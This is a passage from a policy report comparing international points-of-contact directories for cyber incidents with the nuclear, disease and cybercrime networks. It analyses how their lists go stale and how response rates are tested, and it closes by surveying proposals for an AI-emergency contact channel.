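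A study commissioned by the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates training and aid in this field, found that limited staff and money left many small and developing countries largely inactive in cyber diplomacy (GFCE, 2021). In July 2026, the Permanent Mission of Australia said at the UN that many states can join confidence-building measures in a meaningful way only if they have the necessary technical, policy and institutional foundations. Ghana had asked in 2024 for webinars, workshops and fellowships to train police and the people who protect critical infrastructure, as well as CERTs.

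When the directory opened in May 2024, UNODA planned to have its introductory tutorial ready by August but was still looking for governments to fund the more specialised e-learning courses. The OAS has trained more than 850 officials since 2017. Its secretariat tries to hold a workshop about every three months and gives nominated contacts priority for places in its masterclasses, so policy officials from different countries get to know each other.

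If a government has one official as both its diplomatic and technical contact, no handover between the two can go wrong, and she may answer faster than two agencies that have to consult each other. But she cannot examine servers and brief a minister at the same time, and when she is on leave, nobody answers either diplomatic or technical calls. Such a state may gain more from a second person who knows where the passwords and telephone numbers are than from more training for the first.

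## Contact networks for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and cybercrime

Treaties on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and cybercrime require every member state to have a contact available at all hours, even though a small government with a single cyber official cannot keep that person on call every night. Only three of the ten directories that Dominioni reviewed came with a binding requirement to name a contact. If a legal duty makes contacts answer, the older treaty networks should do better in tests than the OSCE and UN lists. The cybercrime network does look much faster, but its legal basis is only one of several plausible reasons.

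### Nuclear accidents

After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, and by then a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under Article 2, a state where an accident happens must "forthwith notify" the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must report what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where, and then promptly send information that helps other countries limit the harm.

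The convention sets no deadline in hours. It applies only when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state, so officials must judge whether an accident meets those conditions before they are obliged to notify anyone. Radiation meters make this easier than judging a blackout. They also let neighbouring countries detect a serious release that nobody has reported, which gives governments less reason to stay silent.

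Article 7 requires every party to tell the IAEA which authorities are competent and which contact point sends and receives notifications, and to report any change promptly. The contact points "shall be available continuously". Article 6 requires a prompt response, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more information. The rules of the UN directory for ICT incidents don't require continuous availability or a prompt response.

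Each state names a national warning point and one or more competent authorities. The warning point is staffed at all hours and may be a police or civil protection control room. Its staff must recognise the message, confirm it and alert the competent authority, but they don't need to understand reactors. The authority's specialists assess the event and deal with other countries. A country with only three radiation experts can therefore respond at night, provided the control room has their current telephone numbers.

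The competent authorities exchange reports in a standard format on a protected IAEA website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. They therefore have a secure channel before an accident happens, which the UN directory does not provide.

The IAEA tests these arrangements in Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, at three levels. ConvEx-1, the simplest, tests whether states and international organisations can respond to an alert at any time. The competent authority and the IAEA's emergency centre have to make contact within a set time, and the centre also confirms the registered contact details. ConvEx-2 tests whether states can exchange information quickly and correctly and arrange assistance. ConvEx-3 is a full rehearsal of the response to a major accident.

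The IAEA publishes attendance for its larger exercises. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part in the latest ConvEx-3, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The exercise ran for 36 hours in June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. The IAEA invited the emergency contact points of all its roughly 180 member states to a recent ConvEx-2 exercise about a fictional accident at Tihange in Belgium, and people from 28 countries took part.

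Neither figure is a response rate, because a contact who read the Tihange invitation and declined counts the same as one who never opened it. Exercises this long also demand far more of a government than confirming an alert. But a 36-hour exercise forces participants to change shifts and brief their replacements, which the UN's three-hour simulation could not do.

The network also handles real events. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of its annual report for 2021, describes Thailand's requests for assistance, which led to the agency's first virtual assistance mission. That year the agency also strongly encouraged its members to answer its queries promptly when an event worried the public or the media, even if it had little or no effect on safety. This suggests that some governments had been slow to answer queries about events below the convention's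 threshold.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, set deadlines in hours for the duties that the nuclear convention leaves vague. Every state must have a National IHR Focal Point to communicate with the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO stresses that focal points are offices or centres, "not individual people", and that they are accessible at all times. The contact should therefore remain in place when an official resigns, although the office has to keep its telephone number and duty roster current.

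A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern. The 24 hours start only when officials have made their assessment, so a slow or reluctant ministry can postpone the deadline by delaying the assessment. Officials decide using four questions in an annex to the regulations: whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. Governments have no agreed criteria of this kind for ICT incidents.

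WHO can ask a state to verify reports of a possible outbreak from the press or other sources, without waiting for the state to notify it. The state then has 24 hours to send an initial reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever information it has on the event. If it refuses to work with WHO on a sufficiently serious risk, WHO may share what it knows with other states. A government that ignores the request may therefore lose control over what other states learn about the event, whereas one that ignores a message sent through the UN directory for ICT incidents risks only making the sender suspicious.

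The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, publishes unusually detailed figures on how this works. Between July 2023 and March 2024, its systems screened about 1.64 million articles, according to PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024). Staff found 1,590 potential signals and judged that 22 needed verification from a government. They obtained it for 19, and the three unanswered requests had all gone to Venezuela.

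PAHO does not say why Venezuela did not respond, and the report does not show how many of the 19 answers arrived within 24 hours. Unlike OSCE and UNODA, however, PAHO publishes requests and responses by country, so a neighbouring health ministry can see where it should expect no answer.

According to the same report, national authorities were the first source of information for 94 of the 118 events that PAHO assessed in those months, and 75 of the 94 came through focal points. This reporting gives the officials regular practice, and ordinary use is likely to reveal a wrong address.

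PAHO also tests whether it can reach the focal points by telephone and email. Its latest round, in December 2024, completed 18 consecutive years of testing. In December 2023, PAHO reached 29 of the 35 states in the Americas, or 83%, by both methods. In June 2024, it reached 33, or 94% (PAHO, 2024). PAHO's test is more demanding than UNODA's, which covers only email, but its results are less informative about speed because PAHO does not publish how long each contact took.

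Contacts are often harder to reach by telephone than by email. WHO's office for the Western Pacific has run a simulation called Exercise Crystal almost every year since 2008. In 2024 the organisers reached all 35 participating countries and areas by email but only 21 by telephone. Over the whole period, they reached an average of 99% by email and 64% by telephone, even though the participants had signed up for the exercise and were bound by a treaty to be accessible at all times.

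Exercise Crystal also tests whether agencies within a government pass information to each other. The 2023 scenario was a radiological event, which a health ministry cannot handle alone, but only 17 of 33 participants consulted another agency. Respondents to a WHO-commissioned evaluation shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic mostly knew their duties, but many worried about how WHO would use what they reported. The evaluators found no evidence of deliberate non-compliance. That finding deserves some caution because it relies on interviews and surveys, and few officials would admit to hiding an outbreak.

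Amendments agreed in 2024 are meant to strengthen the domestic side, and they took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. Each of these states must now have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the whole government carries out the regulations, while the focal point continues to communicate with WHO. One office may do both jobs. WHO (2025) sent a circular letter inviting governments to explain the division of work to every domestic body involved. A new authority could give a junior focal point the backing it lacks, or it could add another office that must approve a message before the 24 hours run out. The negotiators rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events below the level of an international emergency, so the regulations still lack a formal middle category.

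### Cybercrime

The cybercrime networks are most similar to the power-company case because their contacts deal with rented servers and foreign hosting companies every week. The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which countries outside Europe can also join. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022) explains that the drafters wanted a faster channel than ordinary police cooperation because a suspect can delete data on another continent with a few keystrokes. Countries that join the convention must also join its 24/7 contact network.

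Article 35 requires each party to designate a contact who is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to ensure "immediate assistance" in investigating computer crimes or collecting electronic evidence. The contact must be able to give technical advice, have data preserved, collect evidence, supply legal information and help locate suspects, or get another agency to do so. Each party must also have trained and equipped staff available. CBM 8 and Annex A require nothing comparable. A contact who can only forward emails does not satisfy Article 35 unless the office that receives them can act quickly.

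The most common request is to preserve data. A's police contact would ask B's to make sure that the hosting company keeps its records about the servers. The company does not hand them over yet. A then has time to prepare a formal request for disclosure, which a court or ministry in B can examine at its own pace. Separating preservation from disclosure makes it much easier for B to reply quickly, because preserving the records commits it to very little. At the network's 2024 meeting, Chile's representative said that a 2023 law there lets prosecutors ask providers to keep data for 90 days, with one extension of up to a month.

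The convention would not help much if B's government had ordered the attack. Article 29 lets a state refuse to preserve data if it considers the offence political or thinks compliance would harm its sovereignty or security. The channel also commits A to treating the blackout as a crime. That suits the first hours, when A doesn't know who is responsible, but police officers cannot discuss troops on the disputed border.

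By November 2025, 81 parties had contact points, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025). Police forces run 68 of the contact points, prosecutors 19 and cybersecurity agencies three. Many police forces already have a control room open all night, so they can add this duty more cheaply than a foreign ministry could.

The Council of Europe runs ping tests by email and has published the distribution of response times, which neither the OSCE nor UNODA has done. The table combines the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2023) with its 2024 update. Both tests cover 68 parties.

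| Parties that had answered within | 7 June 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| 48 hours | 65 | 68 |
| 6 days | 68 | 68 |

Half of the parties answered within half an hour in 2023 and within an hour in 2024. The last reply took more than three days in 2023 but no more than 30 hours in 2024. In February 2024, 30 of the 68 parties took over an hour to answer, although their treaty contacts were supposed to be available at any time.

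The two dates were a Wednesday and a Monday. Many of the contacts are in Europe and may have received the message during office hours, depending on when the secretariat sent it. A test on a Saturday night would be a better check of whether the network operates around the clock.

In its own 2023 assessment, the Council of Europe said that almost all contact points respond within a reasonable time but "not all are equally active". A year later it said that the network functions and that parties use it mainly for preservation requests. The Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024) records, for example, that in May 2024 Spanish investigators working on online child sexual exploitation asked the Philippines for basic subscriber information and received it in good time. Costa Rica reported good collaboration with the United States, France and Albania. Members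 chose which successes to report, and the Council of Europe does not publish how many requests contacts send or how many get no answer.

A second protocol to the convention will give the contacts new tasks. The Council of Europe's *Ninth annual meeting of the Network of 24/7 points of contact* (2025) reports that they discussed a template for requests under the protocol's Article 9. That article allows contacts to obtain stored data quickly, without a formal request for legal assistance, when someone's life or safety is at significant and imminent risk. A blackout that has cut power to a hospital could well qualify.

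#### The G7 network and the UN convention

The US Department of Justice manages a separate 24/7 network for preserving data, which belongs to the G7. The network had 101 members by October 2024, more than the Budapest network, and states can join without ratifying a treaty. INTERPOL runs a third network. Officials at the 2024 meeting recommended that a country in several networks put the same staff in charge of all of them. This would spare small states some duplication, but a team that was unavailable or overwhelmed would miss calls from every network.

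Article 41 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime imposes a similar duty. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it needs forty parties to enter into force. Each party must designate a contact available at all hours to provide the same kinds of help, as well as electronic data to avert an emergency. The UN keeps a register of these contacts and sends parties an updated list every year. The article does not provide for ping tests, and the list could be badly out of date before the next update unless parties report changes in between. States may also use their existing networks.

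The new UN convention could matter most for states outside the Budapest system. Russia, the convention's main sponsor, never joined the Budapest Convention. If Russia and some of the governments that accuse it of cyberattacks all ratify the UN treaty, their police contacts will have to assist each other around the clock, subject to the usual grounds for refusal. Their record would show whether governments that distrust one another answer requests when they have a legal duty to do so. No published test has yet examined this.

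### Legal duty and response

The table compares these networks with the two main directories for ICT incidents.

| Network | Duty to name a contact | Hours | Deadline | Tests | Latest published result | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents (IAEA) | Treaty | All | Notify "forthwith"; set time limit in alert drills | Alert drills and exercises at three levels | Over 75 countries joined the 2025 exercise, which is not a response rate | Help for Thailand in 2021 |
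| Disease outbreaks (WHO) | Treaty | All | 24 hours to notify after assessment; 24 hours to answer a verification request | Telephone and email tests, simulations | Americas, June 2024: 33 of 35 states reached both ways | First source for 75 of 118 events in the Americas |
| Cybercrime (Budapest) | Treaty | All | "Immediate assistance", with no number of hours | Email ping tests | February 2024: 62 of 68 parties within 24 hours | Regular requests to preserve data |
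| Cybercrime (G7) | Voluntary | All | Not given | Not given | Not given | Requests to preserve data |
| Cybercrime (UN convention) | Treaty, for states that ratify | All | "Immediate assistance", with no number of hours | None in Article 41 | None | None documented |
| ICT incidents (OSCE) | Political commitment | Not set | Varies with the task | Communication checks | 2016: 48 of 57 states, median 14 hours | A few exchanges |
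| ICT incidents (UN directory) | Voluntary | Not set | 48 hours for ping tests, none for requests | Email ping tests, one simulation | December 2024: 92 of 112 listed states | Mostly known from complaints |

A legal duty seems to help most with getting states to name a contact. Every party to the Budapest Convention had a contact point by June 2023, and all 35 states in the Americas confirmed or updated the details of their focal points under the health regulations in early 2024. About a third of UN members are still missing from the voluntary directory. The Budapest figure exaggerates the effect, because a government that didn't want to maintain a contact point could stay out of the convention. The health regulations are better evidence, since they bind nearly every state. But the OSCE got 56 of its 57 states to name contacts without a treaty, after several years of persuasion.

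The difference in response rates is smaller. Within 48 hours, 96% of the Budapest parties had answered in June 2023 and all of them had in February 2024, compared with 82% of listed states in the UN's test and an estimated 94% in the OSCE's first check, which had no time limit. The nuclear network's figures cannot be compared with these because they measure attendance at an exercise.

The Budapest network's typical contact answered within an hour, while the median response time in the OSCE's check was over 14 hours. The OSCE figure is much older, however, and the two organisations may have sent their messages at different times of day.

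Results also vary widely under the same legal duty. PAHO's success rate rose from 83% to 94% in six months, more than a year before the amended health regulations took effect. Focal points in the Western Pacific must answer both email and the telephone, but do far better with email. The slowest Budapest party's response time fell from several days to 30 hours without any change to Article 35. Something more practical than the law must have caused these differences, such as a corrected address, a reminder or a better duty roster.

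Staffing is probably the largest of the other causes. Police control rooms were open at night long before they had to answer foreign requests. Frequent use matters too, since an officer who handles preservation requests every week will recognise a ping test and know where to reply. A contact in the UN directory may go a year without receiving anything except UNODA's emails. The countries also differ, since states that join the Budapest Convention have chosen to cooperate on cybercrime and had to create a contact point. The Council of Europe trains their staff, and in 2025 it held regional exercises for the Pacific and Africa with help from experienced contacts in Serbia and France.

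Trust between governments probably explains little of the difference in test results, because in every network a secretariat, not a rival state, sends the test message. Trust matters much more for real requests. Dominioni distinguishes "vertical" directories, in which contacts mainly report to a secretariat, from "horizontal" ones, in which they deal with each other. The health network is largely vertical, so a ministry verifying an outbreak replies to WHO staff, whereas a foreign ministry asked about a cyberattack may be replying to the state accusing it. A treaty cannot remove that difficulty, but it does make refusing to answer harder to justify.

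A treaty can still improve staffing indirectly. An agency head who wants money for a night desk has a stronger case if the law requires one, and a foreign government can complain when nobody answers the phone. But governments do not always complete the related paperwork. By June 2025, two years after the Budapest parties asked for a draft of a companion directory of the authorities that handle extradition and formal legal assistance, only 70 of the 78 had supplied their details, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025).

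Comparing the G7 network with the one under the Budapest Convention would be the best way to separate the effect of the law from these other causes. The contacts in both networks do much the same job, and some countries belong to both, but the G7 network is not based on a treaty. The US Department of Justice and the Council of Europe could send the same test message at the same hour and compare the responses of countries that belong to only one network. This would tell them far more about the value of a legal duty than the existing figures do.

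## Stale entries and what a response rate measures

Test results from different networks are hard to compare, partly because they depend on how recently someone corrected the stale entries in each list. An entry is stale when the person or address in it is out of date, or when the contact no longer has the authority to act. The results also depend on whether the tester calculates the response rate as a percentage of contacts, of listed states or of all members.

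### Who looks after the lists

When Dominioni wrote his 2023 study for UNIDIR, he knew of no earlier research on how secretariats run their directories. Between March and June 2022, he interviewed people involved with ten directories, including those of the Arms Trade Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, INTERPOL, and the OSCE, OAS, G7 and Budapest networks. On average, two people in a secretariat look after the directory, usually alongside other duties. A few secretariats hire temporary staff when the whole list needs an update. Only four of the ten directories have a dedicated budget, and three of those budgets come from voluntary contributions.

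Six of the ten secretariats are responsible for exercises or communication checks. The other four probably learn that an entry is stale only when the state reports it or another government complains. Two people can send a test email to 300 contacts in a morning. Following up the 60 or 70 who don't answer takes much longer, because they have to find out who now does each job in a foreign administration.

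Secretariats often lack data on how much governments use their directory, and counting log-ins would help only a little. Some directories give each state a single shared password, so the manager can't tell which office looked something up. Four of the ten have no log-ins to count because they are offline, usually as a document the secretariat emails to governments. It would be simpler to ask every contact once a year how many messages they had sent and received through the directory, and how many got an answer.

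Dominioni also surveyed UN members about the global directory they were then negotiating. Only 41 governments replied, including Russia but not the United States or China, and just three were African. All but two called the directory essential or somewhat important. All 41 wanted the secretariat to maintain the directory, 34 wanted it to remind states to update their entries, and 30 wanted it to run exercises or checks. Most did not want states to be required to name a contact. The governments that replied were probably keener on contact points than the rest, so support among all members may have been weaker.

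### How an entry goes stale

The simplest cause of a stale entry is that a diplomat moves to another embassy and her handover notes don't mention the directory. If the directory's manager sends a reminder to her old address, nobody reads it. Dominioni therefore recommends sending reminders to a different address from the one in the entry.

Reorganisations can make entries stale in ways that are harder to spot. Suppose a government moves its incident response team from the telecommunications ministry to a new cyber agency. The listed official stays at the ministry and loses the authority to make requests of hosting companies. She keeps her email address and answers every ping test, so the test results don't show that her entry is stale.

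Dominioni advises governments to name an office instead of an individual, because individuals fall ill, go on holiday and change jobs. The governments in his survey slightly preferred a general email address to a personal one. A shared mailbox keeps working when someone leaves, but it can go unread for months if everyone with access assumes that a colleague is checking it. It also rarely returns an error message, so the directory's manager sees only that nobody has replied. Naming both the office and the person currently responsible for its mailbox would avoid much of this, although somebody must then keep that name up to date.

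Often nobody is clearly responsible for updating a state's directory entry. The cyber agency and the foreign ministry may each expect the other to report a change. Pleil reports that UN members receive an annual reminder to update their contacts' details, but a reminder achieves little if no office is responsible for acting on it. She also found that many states named the same people for the UN directory as for their regional network, so one departure can make two entries stale.

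Some of Dominioni's interviewees had received directory updates from unknown email addresses, or from officials who did not normally deal with the directory. A manager who accepted a false update could send other governments' incident reports to an impostor. Dominioni recommends checking such messages with the foreign ministry or the state's mission. If the update is genuine, the entry stays wrong until someone there replies.

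### How fast a list decays

Dominioni does not measure how long contacts stay in their jobs, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose that every entry is correct on the first day, that contacts change at random after 36 months on average, and that nobody updates the list. In any given month, each contact who is still in place has roughly a one in 36 chance of leaving. The share of stale entries after t months, where T is the average time before a change, is:

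1 - exp(-t/T)

The term exp(-t/T) is the share of contacts who have not yet changed. If T is 36 months, about 15% of entries are stale after 6 months and 28% after 12. The table shows how much the result varies with the assumed turnover.

| Average time before a change | Stale after 6 months | Stale after 12 months | Stale after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 36 months | 15% | 28% | 49% |
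| 48 months | 12% | 22% | 39% |

If a test every six months corrected every stale entry, the stale share would rise from zero to 15% between tests and average about 8%. With one test a year, the average would be 15%. If every state reported changes within thirty days, as the OSCE requires, the stale share would stay below 3% without any tests. Prompt reporting would therefore keep more entries current than frequent testing, but a manager who can schedule tests cannot make a foreign ministry report on time.

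Real departures are less random than the formula assumes. If every contact served exactly three years, and governments listed them at random points in their postings, 17% of entries would be stale after 6 months and 33% after 12. Foreign ministries also tend to move many people at the same time of year, so many entries can go stale within a few weeks. A test just before the annual rotation would give a much better result than one just after it.

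Naming a second contact helps, but less than it first appears, because the same event often affects both. A new government may replace two officials in the same week, or a reorganisation may close two mailboxes. If each contact has a 28% chance of being out of date after a year, and the two are independent, both will be out of date in about 8% of states. If shared events account for 10 of the 28 percentage points, that figure rises to about 14%.

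Two contacts can also fail to answer at once even if their entries are correct, for example on a public holiday or when the government's email system is down. In the UN's test of December 2024, 36% of contacts did not reply in time. If every state had two independent contacts, both would have failed in about 13% of states, but 18% of listed states sent no reply. Some of those states may have had only one contact, so the difference doesn't prove that failures are linked. Where a state has one diplomatic and one technical contact, either can confirm receipt for the state, but the diplomat can't trace a server if the engineer is absent.

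### A share of what?

Pleil gives a response rate of 60 to 70% for the UN's two tests in 2024 but does not say what it is a share of. In the December test, 64% of contacts answered in time, which fits her range, but the rate was 82% as a share of listed states and 48% as a share of all members. Supporters and critics of the directory could each choose the figure that suited their argument.

A second example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. According to Digital Watch, 116 states were in the directory in February 2025. If we assume that 80% of them answer, that is about 93 states. A government that picks one of the 193 UN members at random then has a 48% chance of finding one that has an entry and answers.

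The chances are lower for a pair of states. The probability that two members picked at random both have an entry is 116/193 × 115/192, or about 36%. If each answers with a probability of 80%, independently of the other, the probability that both have an entry and answer is about 23%. That figure applies to a longer exchange, where both need working contacts because the state that called first also has to answer questions. For the first message alone, only the recipient has to answer, so the probability is 29% if the sender needs an entry to log in and 48% if it does not.

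The pairs of states involved in real incidents are not random. Neighbours and rivals have more reason to call each other than Paraguay and Latvia do, and governments with large cyber agencies are probably more likely to have an entry. The chance for the pairs that matter most could be well above 23%, or well below it if rivals avoid the directory. More than 120 states are now in the directory, so the figures for random pairs are slightly better than in the example.

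A rising response rate can hide a lack of progress. If the manager deleted the 23 states that didn't answer, the rate would jump from 80% to 100% of listed states, but no state would be easier to reach. If 30 new states joined instead and only half of them answered, the rate would fall to 74%, but the share of all members that a caller can reach would rise from 48% to 56%. A manager whose superiors judge her by the response rate alone has a reason not to recruit the governments that most need help. Publishing the number of states that answered alongside the number of members would remove most of that incentive.

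### What a 24-hour email test leaves out

Even with the right denominator, a response rate measures performance on a very easy task. The table lists five things a contact needs in a crisis but could lack and still pass a 24-hour email test.

| Left untested | Why a contact can pass anyway | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover at night and at weekends | On a weekday, 24 hours usually include some office hours | A telephone call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, in the contact's time zone |
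| Secure channels | The confirmation goes by ordinary email | An encrypted message containing a code word to send back |
| Language | A standard one-line reply is enough | A question that requires the contact to understand the whole message |
| Authority to answer | Most contacts can confirm receipt without anyone's permission | Asking who could approve the release of a company's records that night |
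| Willingness in a dispute | The message comes from a neutral secretariat | A request from a rival state |

An official who opens the mailbox every weekday at nine would pass nearly every test sent on a working day. In the power-company case, A's message arrives at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the same official would not read it until Monday morning, 55 hours later. The Council of Europe publishes how many parties answered within fifteen minutes, an hour or a day. These figures are more useful than a single pass rate, but they still depend on when the message is sent.

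Four of the five gaps are practical, and a secretariat could test them if it had the staff. A random sample would be enough. One person could call 30 of 300 contacts over a few nights and get a rough idea of how many answer outside office hours.

A state's willingness to answer a request depends on who is asking and what about. In his article for PIR Center, Shakirov asked whether a state could dismiss a request, dispute its facts or ignore it on the grounds that cyber norms are voluntary. A government may answer a rival's question about a criminal gang but refuse one about its own intelligence service, so no test can establish in advance how it will respond.

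### Announced and unannounced tests

If contacts know the date of a test, many will check their entries beforehand, and some will ask a colleague to cover for them. Both make the response rate higher than it would be on an ordinary day, but the checks also improve the directory. An announced test is an easy way for a manager with a small staff to get dozens of governments to correct their details at once.

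Unannounced tests are better evidence of readiness, but they have drawbacks. A test email may arrive while a small team is dealing with a real attack. It may also look like an attack. Cybersecurity officials tell everyone else in government to distrust unexpected messages from unfamiliar senders, so a contact who deletes the email may be careful rather than negligent. If the test includes an invented incident, the sender has to mark it clearly as an exercise, or someone may mistake it for a real one.

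Using both kinds of test would help show why contacts fail to respond. If 90% of contacts answer an announced test and only 60% answer an unannounced one, most of the addresses are good but too few people watch them, and the remedy is a duty roster. If 60% answer both, the addresses of the contacts that don't answer are probably wrong. A manager could run an announced test in spring, after which governments would have no excuse for a stale entry, and an unannounced one in autumn. The nuclear network's short drills, in which contacts must respond within a set time, would be a good model for the autumn test.

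### Whether to publish results by state

If results were reported for each state rather than as an average, a government could see which neighbours are unlikely to answer and arrange another route in advance, perhaps through an embassy or a mutual ally. Such results would also put pressure on governments that neglect their entries, because a foreign ministry that sees its country listed as a non-responder a second time will probably assign someone to check the mailbox.

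The main danger of publishing each state's test results is that states withdraw from the directory. In his 2026 chapter on the UN talks, Dominioni found that several governments insisted on controlling what information they share and how they carry out each measure. Test results are not quite information that states share, because the directory's manager produces them, but a government with a bad result may still object. Countries with only a few cyber officials would often have the worst results, and would look uncooperative when they are only short of staff. A public list could also show attackers which governments are slow to respond.

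A higher response rate could make up for some withdrawals. With the figures assumed in the earlier example, 116 states and a response rate of 80%, about 93 states answer. If publication raised the rate to 90%, a dozen states chosen at random could leave and about the same number would answer. Callers would lose even less if the states that left were mainly ones that never answered. But the number of states that answer is a poor guide, because losing one party to a tense border dispute could do more harm than losing ten states that nobody needs to call.

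As a compromise between full publication and secrecy, UNODA could show the results only to governments with access to the directory, and name a state only after it had missed two tests in a row. This would give the state about six months after the first failure to correct its entry. UNODA could also begin with states that agree to publication. Dominioni suggested something similar for updates in 2023, improving the system with cooperative states first and expecting others to follow. Restricted access and a second chance seem the best compromise because they give callers most of what they need and spare governments most of the embarrassment, although governments that expect to do badly would still have to consent.

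### Whether an unused directory builds trust

Supporters of contact directories often argue that the directories are worth having even if hardly anyone calls. ICT4Peace (2022), a foundation that promotes peaceful uses of information technology, told UN members that confidence grows gradually from consistent behaviour. By that reasoning, a government that answers every test, reports changes to its contact details and attends meetings shows that it is reliable long before an incident. Pleil likewise thinks that concrete results are too narrow a measure of success, because regular exchanges themselves build trust.

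The UN talks partly support this, since agreeing on the directory first made it easier for rival governments to settle practical details. By Dominioni's count, China and Iran spoke on confidence-building measures more often than any other delegation between 2021 and 2025. Small states have made a similar case from experience. In the July 2026 debate transcribed by the United Nations, Vanuatu's delegate said that governments share information within hours when a disaster strikes the islands, and that they should do the same for cyber incidents. Naming a contact also helps a government at home, because it must first decide which office is responsible.

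Sceptics can reply that responding well to a test takes little effort. Shakirov expected requests between friendly states to go smoothly, but he doubted that a directory would overcome old disagreements about attribution and international law. Friendly governments usually have other ways to reach each other, so the directory may work best between states that have little need for it. Consistent behaviour can also destroy confidence if a government consistently ignores requests. Vanuatu's delegate said that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when [a communication channel] is used". A directory that states rarely use can't give them much of that certainty.

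The claim about trust is also hard to disprove, because supporters can cite calls between states as evidence and, when there are no calls, say that trust is growing quietly. The argument is weak unless it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as that contacts answer faster after attending a meeting than they did before. The OSCE Secretariat could check this with the attendance and response-time records it already has.

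That would still measure only how contacts respond to a secretariat. In the OSCE's harder checks, states already write to each other, so the organisers could choose the pairs at random and include some that are on bad terms. If rivals answered each other about as quickly as allies, year after year, the case for trust would be much stronger. If they answered the Secretariat within the hour but didn't answer each other, the sceptics would be right about the pairs of states that governments created the directory for.

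## What a contact directory for AI emergencies would need

An AI emergency is a fast-moving event that an AI system causes or worsens and that could seriously harm more than one state. At the end of 2026, governments have no known international list of officials to call in such an emergency. Some governments have endorsed the idea of alerts, the United States and China have agreed to open a line of communication, and a few laws require developers to report incidents to their own regulators. A real case and a hypothetical one show how far a warning would get through these channels.

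### What exists at the end of 2026

The broadest promise is the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security that political leaders and company heads signed on 9 November 2026. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories consider rapid alert systems essential and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. The next paragraph is weaker, as they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents and on early signs of serious harm, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration has no list of contacts, no deadline and no definition of a serious incident. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

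The Dutch list of signatories has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian statement, lists six states and ten companies and adds that others can still sign. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. An alert system among the signatories would therefore include two of the leading American developers but not their government.

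The declaration also mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Union and nine countries, including the United States but not China, founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. The signatories want the network to help make test methods and results easier to compare, but they give it no role in emergencies.

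The United States and China announced their own line during a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' statements, which provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November. The White House text refers to "SI incidents", because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", and the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Both governments presumably mean the same thing, but a duty officer would need a definition to decide whether an event qualifies. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

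Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's role adds to the staffing question because a finance ministry is unlikely to have people on duty overnight who can assess a cyberattack.

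Think tanks have also proposed such lines. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before they face a crisis. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system that would help keep conflicts from starting or escalating. The experience of the Budapest Convention's cybercrime network is consistent with their advice, since its contacts handle regular requests and mostly answer tests quickly. But a resilient line and regular talks between two capitals would not settle who may call a developer at midnight, or who warns a third country whose hospitals are under attack.

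Developers' legal duties are more precise. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice gives them two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines cover only developers' reports to regulators, not how quickly a regulator must warn another country's government.

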